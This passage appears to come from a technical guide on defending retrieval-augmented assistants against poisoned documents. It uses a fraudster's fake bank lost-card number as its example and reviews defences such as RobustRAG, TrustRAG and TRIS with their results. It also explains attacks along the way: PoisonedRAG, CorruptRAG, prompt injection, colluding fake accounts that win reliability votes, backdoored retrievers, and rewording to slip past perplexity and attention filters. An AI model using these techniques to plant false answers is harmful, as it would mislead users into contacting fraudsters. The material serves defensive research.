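| Passage | Relevance | Reliability | Score |
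|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's forum post | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Help page on lost cards | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Help page on card security | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Branch leaflet on cards | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

By relevance alone, the post ranks first and the leaflet misses out. With reliability included, the post drops to fourth and loses its place.

The formula can also rank official pages too high. A help page about opening hours with a relevance of 0.40 would score 0.38, higher than even a perfectly relevant forum post. For the question about old phones, useless official pages would push out the only useful thread. Applying a minimum relevance before the weighting prevents this. So does keeping a separate reliability score for each subject, since the forum may be much more reliable on phones than on card security.

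### Learning reliability from agreement

Checking statements by hand is slow. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose RA-RAG, which estimates reliability from how often sources agree. It splits the knowledge base by source and has the model answer a set of check questions from each source separately. Then it repeats two steps until the weights settle:

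1. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer and take the answer with the highest total. All weights start at 1.
2. Score each source by the share of its answers that matched the winners, leaving out questions on which it had nothing. Then set its new weight to (number of sources × share) − 1.

A source gains weight when it agrees with good sources, so it counts for more in the next round. When users ask real questions, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four that contain an answer, then takes a weighted vote among them. Relevance only determines whether a source is included in the vote; RA-RAG doesn't multiply two scores as the bank's formula does.

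In one of the paper's examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Of six sources, three have no answer, two give November 2018, and one gives the correct date, November 2017. If all votes count equally, November 2018 wins. RA-RAG instead weights each vote by its earlier estimate of the source's reliability. The two wrong sources, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, get weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The correct source, at 0.89, gets a weight of 4.34, so the correct date wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

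Relevance mattered more as the number of sources grew. With 1,000 sources, taking the four most reliable gave 68.9% accuracy on Natural Questions, while requiring each of the four to contain an answer gave 76.8%. Consulting all 1,000 gave 78.0% but took 1,000 model calls per question instead of about nine.

The method also has to distinguish answers that come from a source from answers the model can give without it. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B still answered 26% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly, and the method would have credited the source for those answers. A filter that rejects answers the documents don't support reduced this rate to 4%.

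Hwang and colleagues then tested nine sources, some of which gave false information 90% of the time while the rest were right 90% of the time. Accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B was:

| False sources out of nine | Standard RAG | Equal vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

With seven false sources, RA-RAG did as well as a version that knew every source's true reliability. Two good sources could outweigh seven bad ones because the researchers had each bad source pick its false answer independently from nine options, so the bad sources rarely agreed with one another.

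The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. Two politicians scored 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. An account that posts breaking news on X scored 0.66, compared with 0.74. The estimates are close, but the claims were public and the news results may have included the fact-checks themselves. The bank's lost-card number has no such news coverage, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics have few references to compare against.

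### New sources, fake identities and takeovers

A new honest source loses the most weight when it is the first to be right. If the bank changes its number in March and three old pages still list the previous one, the page with the new number disagrees with the majority and gets less weight. Validity dates can fix this by removing the old pages from the comparison. Staff can also audit a new source early. Under the bank's formula, eight correct statements out of eight raise the source's score from 0.5 to 0.9.

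Fake identities are a more serious problem for learning from agreement. Suppose one fraudster runs five accounts against three honest sources, and all five accounts give the same false answers to the check questions. The false answers win the opening vote by five to three. The fake accounts then get a weight of 7 each because they agree with every winning answer, while the honest sources agree with none and get −1. Repeating the steps doesn't change the result. The fraudster could instead have the accounts answer every check question correctly, so that they earn the same weight of 7 as the honest sources, and lie only about the lost-card number. The false number would win that vote by 35 to 21. Hwang and colleagues did not test sources that collude.

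The bank can defend against this by counting all unverified accounts as one source, which makes the vote three against one. However, an expert on the forum gets no more weight than other unverified users until the bank verifies their identity.

If an attacker takes over a trusted source, the source keeps the weight it earned before the takeover. If staff then audit ten more statements from the help pages and find all ten false, the pages' reliability falls only from 0.94 to 0.86. RA-RAG also reacts slowly because it updates its estimates periodically. Hwang and colleagues name account hacking as a risk. The operator needs a separate check that suspends a source after a few serious errors, whatever its history.

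In an experiment with web search, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats a document's place in the search results as a sign of its reliability. One version of the system draws 20 batches of two documents from the top 50, giving each document a 10% lower chance than the one above it. The model answers from each batch, and the system keeps the largest group of batches whose answers don't contradict each other. The top document should appear in about four of the 20 batches, while the fiftieth should appear in any batch for only about 2% of questions.

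The researchers replaced one document with a prompt injection and measured accuracy on Natural Questions:

| Model and system | No attack | Rank 1 | Rank 25 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 60.8% | 40.4% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B, weighted | 62.8% | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, undefended | 55.0% | 39.4% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weighted | 58.0% | 50.4% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
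| GPT-4o mini, undefended | 65.4% | 30.2% | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted | 68.6% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Corrupting the top document lowered the weighted system's accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while corrupting a lower-ranked document lowered it by at most 4. RobustRAG, an older defence that ignores rank, lost 1 to 3 points when the top document was corrupt, but it was less accurate than the weighted system without an attack for all three models. Weighting therefore protects well against weak sources but makes the system more dependent on strong ones.

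Search rank is a fair sign of reliability only because search engines have spent decades fighting spam. In the bank's knowledge base, rank reflects only similarity to the question. An operator who used it as a reliability score would give more weight to documents an attacker wrote to match the question, so the weights should come from audits or provenance.

### Changing how documents are embedded

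*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two defences against text that attackers add to an irrelevant document to make it rank well.

RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of a document tends to get a vector similar to the whole document's. It cuts each document into five fragments, embeds each one, and averages the vectors of every possible group of three. This gives ten vectors per document, which go into ten separate indexes. The system searches all ten and keeps the documents that appear most often. If the planted text is in one fragment, averaging dilutes its effect, and four of the ten groups don't contain it.

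RAGMask works on the search results. It fetches more documents than it needs, then hides one short stretch of each document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the shortened documents again.

The researchers tested four retrievers on the full Natural Questions collection. In the attack shown here, a language model rewrote irrelevant documents so that the retriever would return them. The table shows how often the retriever found at least one relevant document without an attack, and how often it returned a planted one under attack:

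| Retriever | Relevant found: no defence, RAGPart, RAGMask | Planted returned: no defence, RAGPart, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78%, 54%, 69% | 91%, 6%, 8% |
| ANCE | 55%, 18%, 35% | 79%, 3%, 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94%, 76%, 80% | 81%, 7%, 4% |
| GTE Large | 69%, 49%, 59% | 70%, 5%, 7% |

Both defences nearly eliminated exposure to this attack, although the paper's "attack success rates" count retrieved documents, not wrong answers. On average, RAGPart lowered the share of questions with a relevant document by 25 points and RAGMask by 13, which makes the abstract's claim that the defences preserve utility hard to accept. The paper's labels also suggest that RAGMask's exposure and utility figures may come from different mask lengths, so one setting might not achieve both.

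A looser threshold makes RAGMask less disruptive to ordinary retrieval but also less protective. In a test on financial questions, the strictest threshold reduced exposure from 95% to 7%, but the share of questions with a relevant document retrieved also fell from 74% to 66%. A threshold ten times looser did not harm ordinary retrieval but left exposure at 49%.

RAGPart embeds each fragment only once, but it has to store and search ten vectors per document. RAGMask needs extra embedding runs for every question. For 20 candidates of 200 tokens each, hiding ten tokens at a time takes 400 extra runs.

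Neither defence would help much with the lost-card question. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the defences can't stop a false document that is naturally similar to the question, such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France. The fraudster's post is about the lost-card line, so its rank doesn't depend on a planted stretch of text. The defences are better suited to a marketplace where a seller adds text to make a product appear in unrelated searches.

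### The similarity measure

The choice between cosine similarity and the dot product looks like a technical detail, but it can give an attacker more room. The dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors:

dot product = length of question vector × length of passage vector × cosine

When passages are ranked by dot product, a passage can score higher either because its vector points in a direction closer to the question's or because its vector is longer. If the question's vector has a length of 1, a planted passage with a cosine of 0.6 and a length of 1.5 scores 0.90, while a legitimate passage with a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 1 scores 0.80. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would rank the legitimate passage first.

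In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure made little difference to targeted attacks on the original Natural Questions data. On the medium expansion, where planted passages had more competition, black-box PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) was 13% with cosine similarity and 18% with the dot product. For the CorruptRAG variant not rewritten by a language model, the ASR was 13% with cosine similarity and 46% with the dot product. The largest gap was for Phantom, an attack that makes the system refuse questions containing a chosen phrase. On the original data, its ASR was 0% with cosine similarity and 97% with the dot product.

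An operator can get cosine ranking from a dot-product index by scaling every vector to length 1 before storing it. But some retrievers learn to use vector length during training, so the operator should check that the scaling doesn't make ordinary retrieval worse.

### Skipping retrieval

A system that doesn't retrieve can't be misled by a poisoned document. FLARE drafts its answer in steps and searches only when the model is unsure of the next words. On the original Natural Questions data, it cut the attack success rate from 62% to 11% for black-box PoisonedRAG and from 88% to 12% for the rewritten CorruptRAG. Accuracy rose from 27% under PoisonedRAG and 4% under CorruptRAG to about 65% under both.

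That gain depends on how much harm the attack would have done. On the large expansion, where PoisonedRAG mostly failed, ordinary RAG answered 89% of questions correctly and FLARE only 77%. Adaptive-RAG, which uses the type of question to decide how to retrieve, barely helped. The same two attacks had ASRs of 55% and 83% against it on the original data. It probably still retrieved documents for most of these questions.

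An assistant that skips retrieval relies on its parametric knowledge, so skipping has the same limits as a verification prompt. The bank could let its assistant skip retrieval for general questions but require retrieval for anything about accounts, cards or payments.

### Getting the retriever from a verified source

All of these rankings assume that no one has tampered with the retriever. An attacker who can alter it can train it to favour his text, so he doesn't need to write a persuasive document that matches the question. Dai and colleagues' attack on verification prompts worked this way. Xu and colleagues describe two more examples, TrojanRAG and Backdoored Retrievers, in which a trigger in the question brings up the attacker's passages. Backdoored Retrievers plants that link during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of their benchmark because they considered them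 often unrealistic for systems with closed or publicly trusted retrievers, so its results provide little evidence about a retriever from an unknown source.

An operator should download the model from its publisher, compare the file's hash with the published one, and lock the version so that an update can't replace it unnoticed. Anyone who fine-tunes it should treat the training examples as carefully as documents entering the knowledge base. After any change, the operator can test the model with questions whose correct passages are known. This will reveal general damage but probably not a hidden trigger, since the test questions are unlikely to contain it. Eligibility rules should therefore run outside the retriever and use provenance records instead of vectors, so that even a compromised retriever can return only sources the bank has approved for the question.

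## Filtering retrieved documents before the model reads them

An approved source can still contain false claims. If the bank lets its assistant use the forum for questions about old phones, a fraudster can post a false answer there, and no rule about sources will stop it. A content filter examines the retrieved passages themselves and removes suspicious ones before the model writes its answer. It usually can't check whether a claim is true, so it looks for a trace that poisoning tends to leave, such as odd wording or several near-copies of one text. It therefore misses poisoned passages that lack the trace and removes legitimate ones that happen to have it.

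### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the passage word by word and assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word given the words before it))

If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Some attackers use an optimiser such as HotFlip, which swaps in whatever words move a passage's vector closer to the question's. This often produces unnatural text with very high perplexity, which a simple threshold can catch.

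A false statement in ordinary prose is as predictable as a true one. For example, "The lost-card line has moved" has the same perplexity whether or not it is true. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of clean and poisoned passages overlapped considerably.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes the highest-perplexity of ten retrieved passages, one of which was planted. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the attack success rate (ASR) of a prompt injection fell from 44% to 16%. It rose slightly for PoisonedRAG, from 19% to 20%, and from 35% to 38% for Paradox, another attack that uses fluent false text. For these two attacks, the filter probably removed genuine passages, leaving the planted one with less competition.

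This filter always removes a passage, so it also discards a good one from the results for every question that isn't under attack. A threshold avoids that but still makes many mistakes. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found that whole-passage perplexity wrongly flagged 20% to 22% of clean passages on three standard question sets when there was no attack.

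### Comparing the two halves of a passage

Cheng and colleagues' own system, RAGuard, looks for signs of the join between a PoisonedRAG passage's ranking text and its false claim. When the model needs five passages, RAGuard retrieves 15, splits each one in two and applies three tests:

- **Difference:** it subtracts the second half's log-perplexity from the first half's, and flags results in the top or bottom 2.5% of a reference sample.
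- **Maximum:** it takes the higher of the two log-perplexities and flags the top 2.5%. This catches passages in which both halves are gibberish, so that the difference is small.
- **Similarity:** it flags passages whose similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%.

The reference sample is 1,000 texts drawn at random from the knowledge base. RAGuard removes every passage that fails at least one test and gives the model the best five that remain.

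RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions. With no attack, it wrongly removed 4.3% of clean passages on Natural Questions, 2.5% on MS MARCO and 6.3% on HotpotQA. Because poison is rare in most knowledge bases, even these low error rates can mean that most of the removed passages are clean. If 100 of every 100,000 passages that the bank's assistant retrieves are poisoned, RAGuard would remove about 96 of them and roughly 4,300 clean ones at the Natural Questions rates, so staff shouldn't treat a flag as evidence of an attack.

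The reported rates are also open to doubt. Cheng and colleagues' system removed 40% of clean passages on Natural Questions under attack when it used only the difference and similarity tests, but 2.8% when it used all three tests. Adding a test can't reduce the number of passages that fail at least one, so either the two runs used different settings or one of the figures is wrong.

The similarity threshold is also puzzling, because the test as described should flag nearly every retrieved passage. Almost any passage that a retriever picks from millions will be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts. An operator who wants to try the test should set the threshold using passages that the retriever returned for ordinary questions.

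Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human writers reword the planted passages, and RAGuard still missed at most 7.7% of them. But neither attack, as described, used the filter's scores to adjust the wording. The default scoring model is GPT-2, which anyone can download, so an attacker could keep revising a passage until both halves scored as normal.

### Clusters of near-identical passages

If an attacker uses a language model to write five versions of the same false claim, the five texts will be similar. TrustRAG, a system proposed by Zhou, Lee and colleagues, removes clusters of similar texts and then compares the remaining documents with the model's own knowledge.

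TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages' vectors into two groups using K-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest centre. In outline, it then removes a group whose members are too alike in both meaning and wording. The thresholds are a cosine similarity of 0.85 for meaning and a ROUGE-L score of 0.25 for wording, where ROUGE-L measures how much of two texts consists of the same words in the same order. The wording test is meant to protect legitimate passages that share a group with a single planted one.

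Suppose the bank's assistant retrieves five passages about lost cards. In one case the fraudster has planted three posts. In the other he has planted one, and three of the bank's pages repeat its standard paragraph with the correct number:

| | Three planted posts | One planted post |
|---|---|---|
| Similar group | Three fraudulent posts | Three official pages |
| Cosine, ROUGE-L | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.96, 0.70 |
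| Looser group | Help page and branch leaflet | Fraudulent post and an unrelated thread |
| Cosine, ROUGE-L | 0.72, 0.15 | 0.68, 0.12 |
| Passages left | Help page and branch leaflet | Fraudulent post and an unrelated thread |

The filter works as intended in the first case. In the second, it removes every copy of the correct number and leaves the fraudster's number. The bank could avoid this by keeping one page from each group of similar pages, or by exempting pages whose origin it has verified.

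TrustRAG's remaining steps might still produce the correct answer, but they depend on what the model remembers. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or states that it doesn't know. If it never learned the bank's number, it has nothing useful to write. TrustRAG then uses a second prompt to have the model combine its own passage with the retrieved ones and leave out any that are irrelevant, conflicting or manipulative. A third prompt contains a warning that the external information may not be trustworthy and a request for the best answer. This part of TrustRAG is therefore largely a verification prompt, although the model can also compare the retrieved passages with what it wrote from memory.

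The two parts do different jobs, as the ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions show. The system retrieved five passages per question:

| Planted passages | No defence | Clustering only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against one planted passage because there is no cluster to find. Most of the protection in that row comes from the model's memory, and Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any documents. For a one-passage attack like CorruptRAG, an operator with private data should expect results closer to the "clustering only" column.

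When no poisoned passages had been planted, clustering discarded 12% to 33% of clean passages, depending on the question set and embedding model. Cheng and colleagues, who were testing a rival system, measured TrustRAG's false-positive rate at 21% to 47%. Clustering alone lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 6 percentage points. The full system didn't lower accuracy for any of the nine combinations of model and question set, and often raised it, presumably because the model used its own knowledge when passages were missing. The full system roughly doubled the running time.

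### Three layers in TRIS

A method published in September 2026 combines clustering with two other checks. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, retrieve 50 passages and pass them through up to three layers:

1. **Clustering.** A different embedding model from the retriever's converts the passages to vectors, and K-means sorts them into three groups. TRIS keeps the largest group, or all the passages if no group is clearly the largest.
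2. **Opening words.** TRIS compares the question with the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage. It discards a passage if the overlap in words or short phrases exceeds 0.8, since black-box PoisonedRAG puts the question at the front.
3. **Memory check.** A language model answers the question without documents and then judges each passage separately. TRIS drops a passage that strongly contradicts the model's answer, unless the passage contains evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

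By default, TRIS uses the memory check only when the other two layers disagree. Bin Munir and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three sets, planting five passages per question and using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to write the answers. The success rate of black-box attacks fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Those figures come from the first two layers, which take about 0.35 seconds per question, including the time to write the answer. Running the memory check on every question adds the 16 to 19 seconds mentioned in the abstract.

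The ASRs for each combination of layers on Natural Questions show where the protection comes from:

| Layers in use | Question repeated at the front | Text optimised with HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Opening words | 4% | about 71% |
| Memory check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and opening words | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and memory check | 11% | 28% |
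| All three | 9% | 28% |

Nearly all of the headline improvement comes from detecting the question at the start of the passage. If every planted passage in a benchmark starts with a question, such a filter will score better than it would against other attacks. The test could also remove good pages. Many companies head each entry in their help pages with a customer's question, so the filter could mistake the bank's entry titled "What number do I call about a lost card?" for a planted passage.

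The attacker can avoid the opening-words test with almost no effort by paraphrasing the question. On average, 4.97 of the five planted passages still reached the top 50. With clustering and the opening-words test in place, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 32%, compared with 45% for the same attack with no defence. Running the memory check on every question lowered the rate to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%.

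This memory check has the same weakness as TrustRAG's. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it removed no passages, good or bad, so it gave no protection. Passages that imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer also passed all three layers, and they account for most of the remaining 14% on HotpotQA.

Bin Munir and colleagues did not report how TRIS affects questions that nobody has attacked, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how much clean evidence it discards. In the paraphrasing test, clustering removed about 17 of the 50 passages on Natural Questions and 14 on HotpotQA. Only about 2.5 of the removed passages were poisoned in each case, so clustering discarded around 32% and 27% of the clean passages. With 50 passages, the model can often still find the answer in those that remain. But if only one or two documents cover a subject, losing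 them could easily change the answer.

Retrieving too few passages causes a worse failure. With five, ASR was 93% under the default settings. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering, but the system's fallback rule may also be responsible. If the filters reject every passage, TRIS gives the model the unfiltered set, and those five passages could all be planted. In that case, an operator should have the system retrieve more passages or decline to answer.

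### Contradictions between passages

A filter can also look for passages that disagree with the rest. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, this approach assumes that attackers often optimise poisoned documents for retrieval but leave them inconsistent with other evidence.

ReliabilityRAG, whose weighted sampling method appeared among the ranking controls, also has a simpler version that filters passages by comparing the answers they produce. The model answers the question from each of ten passages separately, and the system drops passages that produce "I don't know". A smaller model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of remaining answers. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

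Comparing answers instead of whole passages should help against CorruptRAG, because a passage's claim that other sources are out of date has less effect when the model reads that passage alone.

Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions with a prompt injection in the top-ranked passage. The contradiction check raised accuracy from 31.2% to 59.6%. With no attack, it barely lowered accuracy, from 66.6% to 66.0%. The main drawback is the computing time for ten extra model runs per question.

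The check fails when the false passages agree and outnumber the true ones. If three fraudulent posts give one number and two help pages give another, it keeps the posts. TrustRAG's clustering would remove those posts because it treats close agreement as suspicious rather than as support. Neither approach is always right, because close agreement may mean that one attacker wrote all the passages or that several people independently know the answer. The bank often can't tell which from the text alone, but it can from provenance records. It should therefore count passages from one account or copied from one page as a single source before running either check.

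As with reliability scores learned from agreement, a genuine update can lose to several outdated pages unless validity dates remove them first.

### Attention and influence on the answer

A single false passage has to outweigh several true ones to change the answer, and doing so may leave a trace inside the model. As a language model writes each word, it assigns attention weights to the earlier words in its input. These weights roughly indicate which words the model is drawing on.

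Choudhary and colleagues' Attention-Variance Filter adds up the weights from the answer to each passage and converts them to percentages. With ten passages, an even split would give each one 10%. Suppose a planted passage gets 28% and the other nine get 8% each. The variance is then:

((28 − 10)² + 9 × (8 − 10)²) ÷ 10 = 36

The variance exceeds the filter's threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes the passage with the highest share of attention. It then recalculates and repeats until the variance falls below the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the operator expects to be corrupt. For closed models such as GPT-4o, whose weights are not available, the researchers used a small open model to compute the attention.

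In the experiment that tested perplexity, the attention filter reduced average ASR from 19% to 7% for PoisonedRAG, from 35% to 4% for Paradox and from 44% to 8% for prompt injection. A prompt warning the model that some passages might be misleading lowered these rates only slightly, to 18%, 34% and 39%. The filter was less effective against CorruptRAG, where it reduced average ASR from 26% to 13%.

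On clean questions, accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 6 points. The filter removed at least one passage from about 24% of clean sets, and from 36% on Natural Questions. Choudhary and colleagues regard this as acceptable because most sets contain several passages with the right answer. They acknowledge that when few passages do, those passages may themselves attract the most attention. In the lost-card question, for example, if only one help page gives the number, the model has to rely on it heavily, and the filter may remove it as an outlier.

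Several planted passages can also split the attention, which lowers the variance. Choudhary and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, and they cap removals at one passage in ten in most tests.

The paper also presents attacks that reword a planted passage until it produces the false answer and draws less attention. These succeeded on 22% of questions on average and 35% at most, in tests of 20 questions per set. Each passage took about 1.7 to 5.2 hours of computing, and the attacker needed access to the model and the exact honest passages. This would be impractical against thousands of questions, but a fraudster with that access might find it worthwhile for a single phone number.

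Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Context Bites* that attention concentrates on poisoned documents during an attack. They report that poisoned answers can have lower perplexity than unpoisoned ones, so the model's confidence in its wording doesn't indicate whether an attacker has misled it.

Removing a passage and checking whether the answer changes tests the passage's influence more directly than attention does. *RAGuard* (2026), a separate system from Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, does this for each retrieved document in turn. It needs an extra model run per document, and it has the same difficulty with a lone legitimate source, since removing the only page with the bank's number would also change the answer.

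## Limiting how much any one document can change the answer

If a content filter fails to recognise a bad document, the document enters the prompt beside the good ones. A single forum post can then override several help pages by describing the number they give as out of date. An operator can limit this damage without knowing which document is bad, by letting each document control only a small part of the answer.

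### One document, one vote

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call this approach isolate-then-aggregate. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers by a fixed rule. For short answers, the simplest version works like this:

1. Retrieve k documents.
2. Ask the model the question k times, with a different document each time. It replies "I don't know" if the document doesn't contain an answer.
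3. Put the answers into a standard form, so that two ways of spacing the same phone number match, and give each document one vote. "I don't know" counts as an abstention.
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

Step 4 is ordinary code, so an instruction hidden in a document can't override it.

Suppose ten documents give seven votes for the right answer, two for one wrong answer and one abstention. An attacker who replaces a correct document takes a vote from the right answer and adds one to the wrong answer, so each replacement shrinks the lead by two:

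| Correct documents replaced | Votes for right answer | Votes for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

In general, the right answer is certain to survive the replacement of any r documents if:

lead > 2 × r

Here the answer leads by five votes, so replacing any two documents can't change it, though replacing some sets of three could. This guarantee is a certificate, a proof that covers every possible attack within a stated limit. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, because each document contributes at most one vote.

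An attacker who can only add documents is weaker, because new documents push out whichever ones rank lowest. Three planted posts might push out the abstention and the two wrong votes, leaving the right answer ahead seven to three. The wrong answer wins only if the planted posts push out enough correct documents.

The bank can use the same inequality on live questions. If it assumes that at most one retrieved document is corrupt, a lead of three or more means that a corrupt document didn't decide the result. When the lead is smaller, the assistant can decline to answer or pass the question to staff.

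### Answers longer than a few words

Exact voting fails when the model phrases the same answer differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG therefore has a version that extracts the distinct keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word a hundred times in one document adds only one to its count. RobustRAG keeps the keywords whose counts reach a threshold and asks the model to write a final answer from them, without showing it the documents.

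For short answers, the threshold is 20% of the number of documents that gave an answer, capped at three. If ten documents answer, a keyword has to appear in two of them. If five or fewer answer, one is enough, so a single planted document can get its own keywords into the final prompt. The certification procedure, as printed, seems to miss this case because it covers keywords from honest documents that an attacker could push over the threshold, but not new keywords that pass without support from honest documents. The certified figures for keywords may therefore be too high on questions that few documents answer.

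Another version combines the documents as the model writes. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, tokens) separately for each document, and RobustRAG adds them up. No document can add more than 1 to any word's total. If the top two totals are too close, the system can use the word the model would have chosen without any documents.

Xiang and colleagues tested these methods on sets of 100 questions, with ten passages from Google Search for each. RealtimeQA consists of questions about the news. The results below are for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and the certificates cover one corrupt passage:

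| Questions | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, passage added | Certified, passage altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Voting | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, short answer | Word by word | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | Word by word | 62% | 29% | 13% |

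The certified accuracy of 38% is a lower bound, so accuracy under a particular attack can be higher. When the researchers attacked the keyword version on RealtimeQA, it still answered 72% of questions correctly, with an ASR of 15%. Without a defence, ASR was 66% for prompt injection and 80% for PoisonedRAG. A cleverer attack might lower accuracy further, but not below 38% if the certificate is sound.

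RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the task and method. Its keyword version also loses a lot of detail in long answers. With no attack, it lowered Mistral-7B's score on short biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100.

### Where the certificate stops

The certificate assumes a limit on the number of corrupt documents among those retrieved but does not enforce it. When half of the ten passages were corrupt, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was zero. The certificate also assumes that the uncorrupted documents are right, so outdated pages can still outvote a genuine update.

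Often, far fewer than k of the retrieved documents contain the correct answer. ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al.) found that the answer appeared word for word in an average of 31% of the passages retrieved by Google Search for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. With ten passages, the right answer might therefore get only two or three votes, which a fraudster could match with two or three posts. For the lost-card question, if one help page has the number and nine documents abstain, a single post produces a tie.

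Voting also fails when the answer depends on combining several documents. Suppose a customer asks whether a replacement card will work abroad straight away. According to one help page, the card stays inactive until the first PIN purchase. According to another, that purchase must be in Britain. Neither page answers the question alone, so neither contributes a vote.

HotpotQA contains many questions of this kind. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 16 to 21 points when there was no attack. On MS MARCO, the change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but they did not test this. Putting several passages in each group also helps, but it leaves fewer votes.

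### Contradiction graphs and document rank

ReliabilityRAG uses the separate answers only to choose documents, and the model then reads the chosen ones together. This preserves much more detail. GPT-4o mini's biographies scored 81 out of 100 with no defence, 61 with RobustRAG and 80 with ReliabilityRAG. When the researchers put a prompt injection in the last of the ten documents, the scores were 10, 61 and 79 respectively.

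The system's contradiction check amounts to drawing a graph, with lines between documents whose answers conflict, and finding the largest set of documents with no lines between them.

Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 give the bank's number, and documents 4 and 5 give the fraudster's. If the checker finds every contradiction, the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other is 1, 2 and 3. If it misses the conflicts between document 5 and the first two, the set 1, 2 and 5 is equally large. ReliabilityRAG then chooses 1, 2 and 3 because document 3 ranks above document 5.

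With a perfect checker and fewer than half of the documents corrupt, the chosen set is exactly the honest documents. Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect checker when at most a fifth are corrupt. The chance of keeping a bad document then shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, provided that:

false contradiction rate < μ ÷ number of honest documents

Here μ is a constant below one half, and a separate condition limits how often the checker misses real contradictions. With eight honest documents, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. With 80, the limit is 0.625%. Adding honest documents therefore strengthens the theorem's guarantee only if the checker also becomes more accurate. The proof also treats the checker's errors as independent, although one oddly worded honest answer could seem to contradict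 many others.

Simulations on small sets are more useful to an operator. Shen and colleagues simulated a checker that reports false contradictions at a 5% rate and misses 20% or 40% of real ones. The system almost never kept a bad document until about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20, were bad. These simulations also assume independent errors and count only relevant documents.

The weighted version of ReliabilityRAG, which draws 20 batches of two documents and favours high-ranked ones, has a different guarantee:

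P(batch is clean) = (1 − w)²

Here w is the share of the sampling weight held by corrupt documents. In the researchers' settings, the top document of 50 holds about 10% of the weight. If only that document is corrupt, about 81% of batches should be clean, and the chance that at least half of the 20 batches are clean is at least 98%. If the top two documents are corrupt, the same bound falls to 62%, and if the top three are, it falls to 3%. These bounds are pessimistic, but they show how heavily the guarantee depends on the highest-ranked sources.

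### Geometric consensus in RAGSentinel

RAGSentinel, from August 2026, looks for agreement in a language encoder's internal numbers instead of in written answers:

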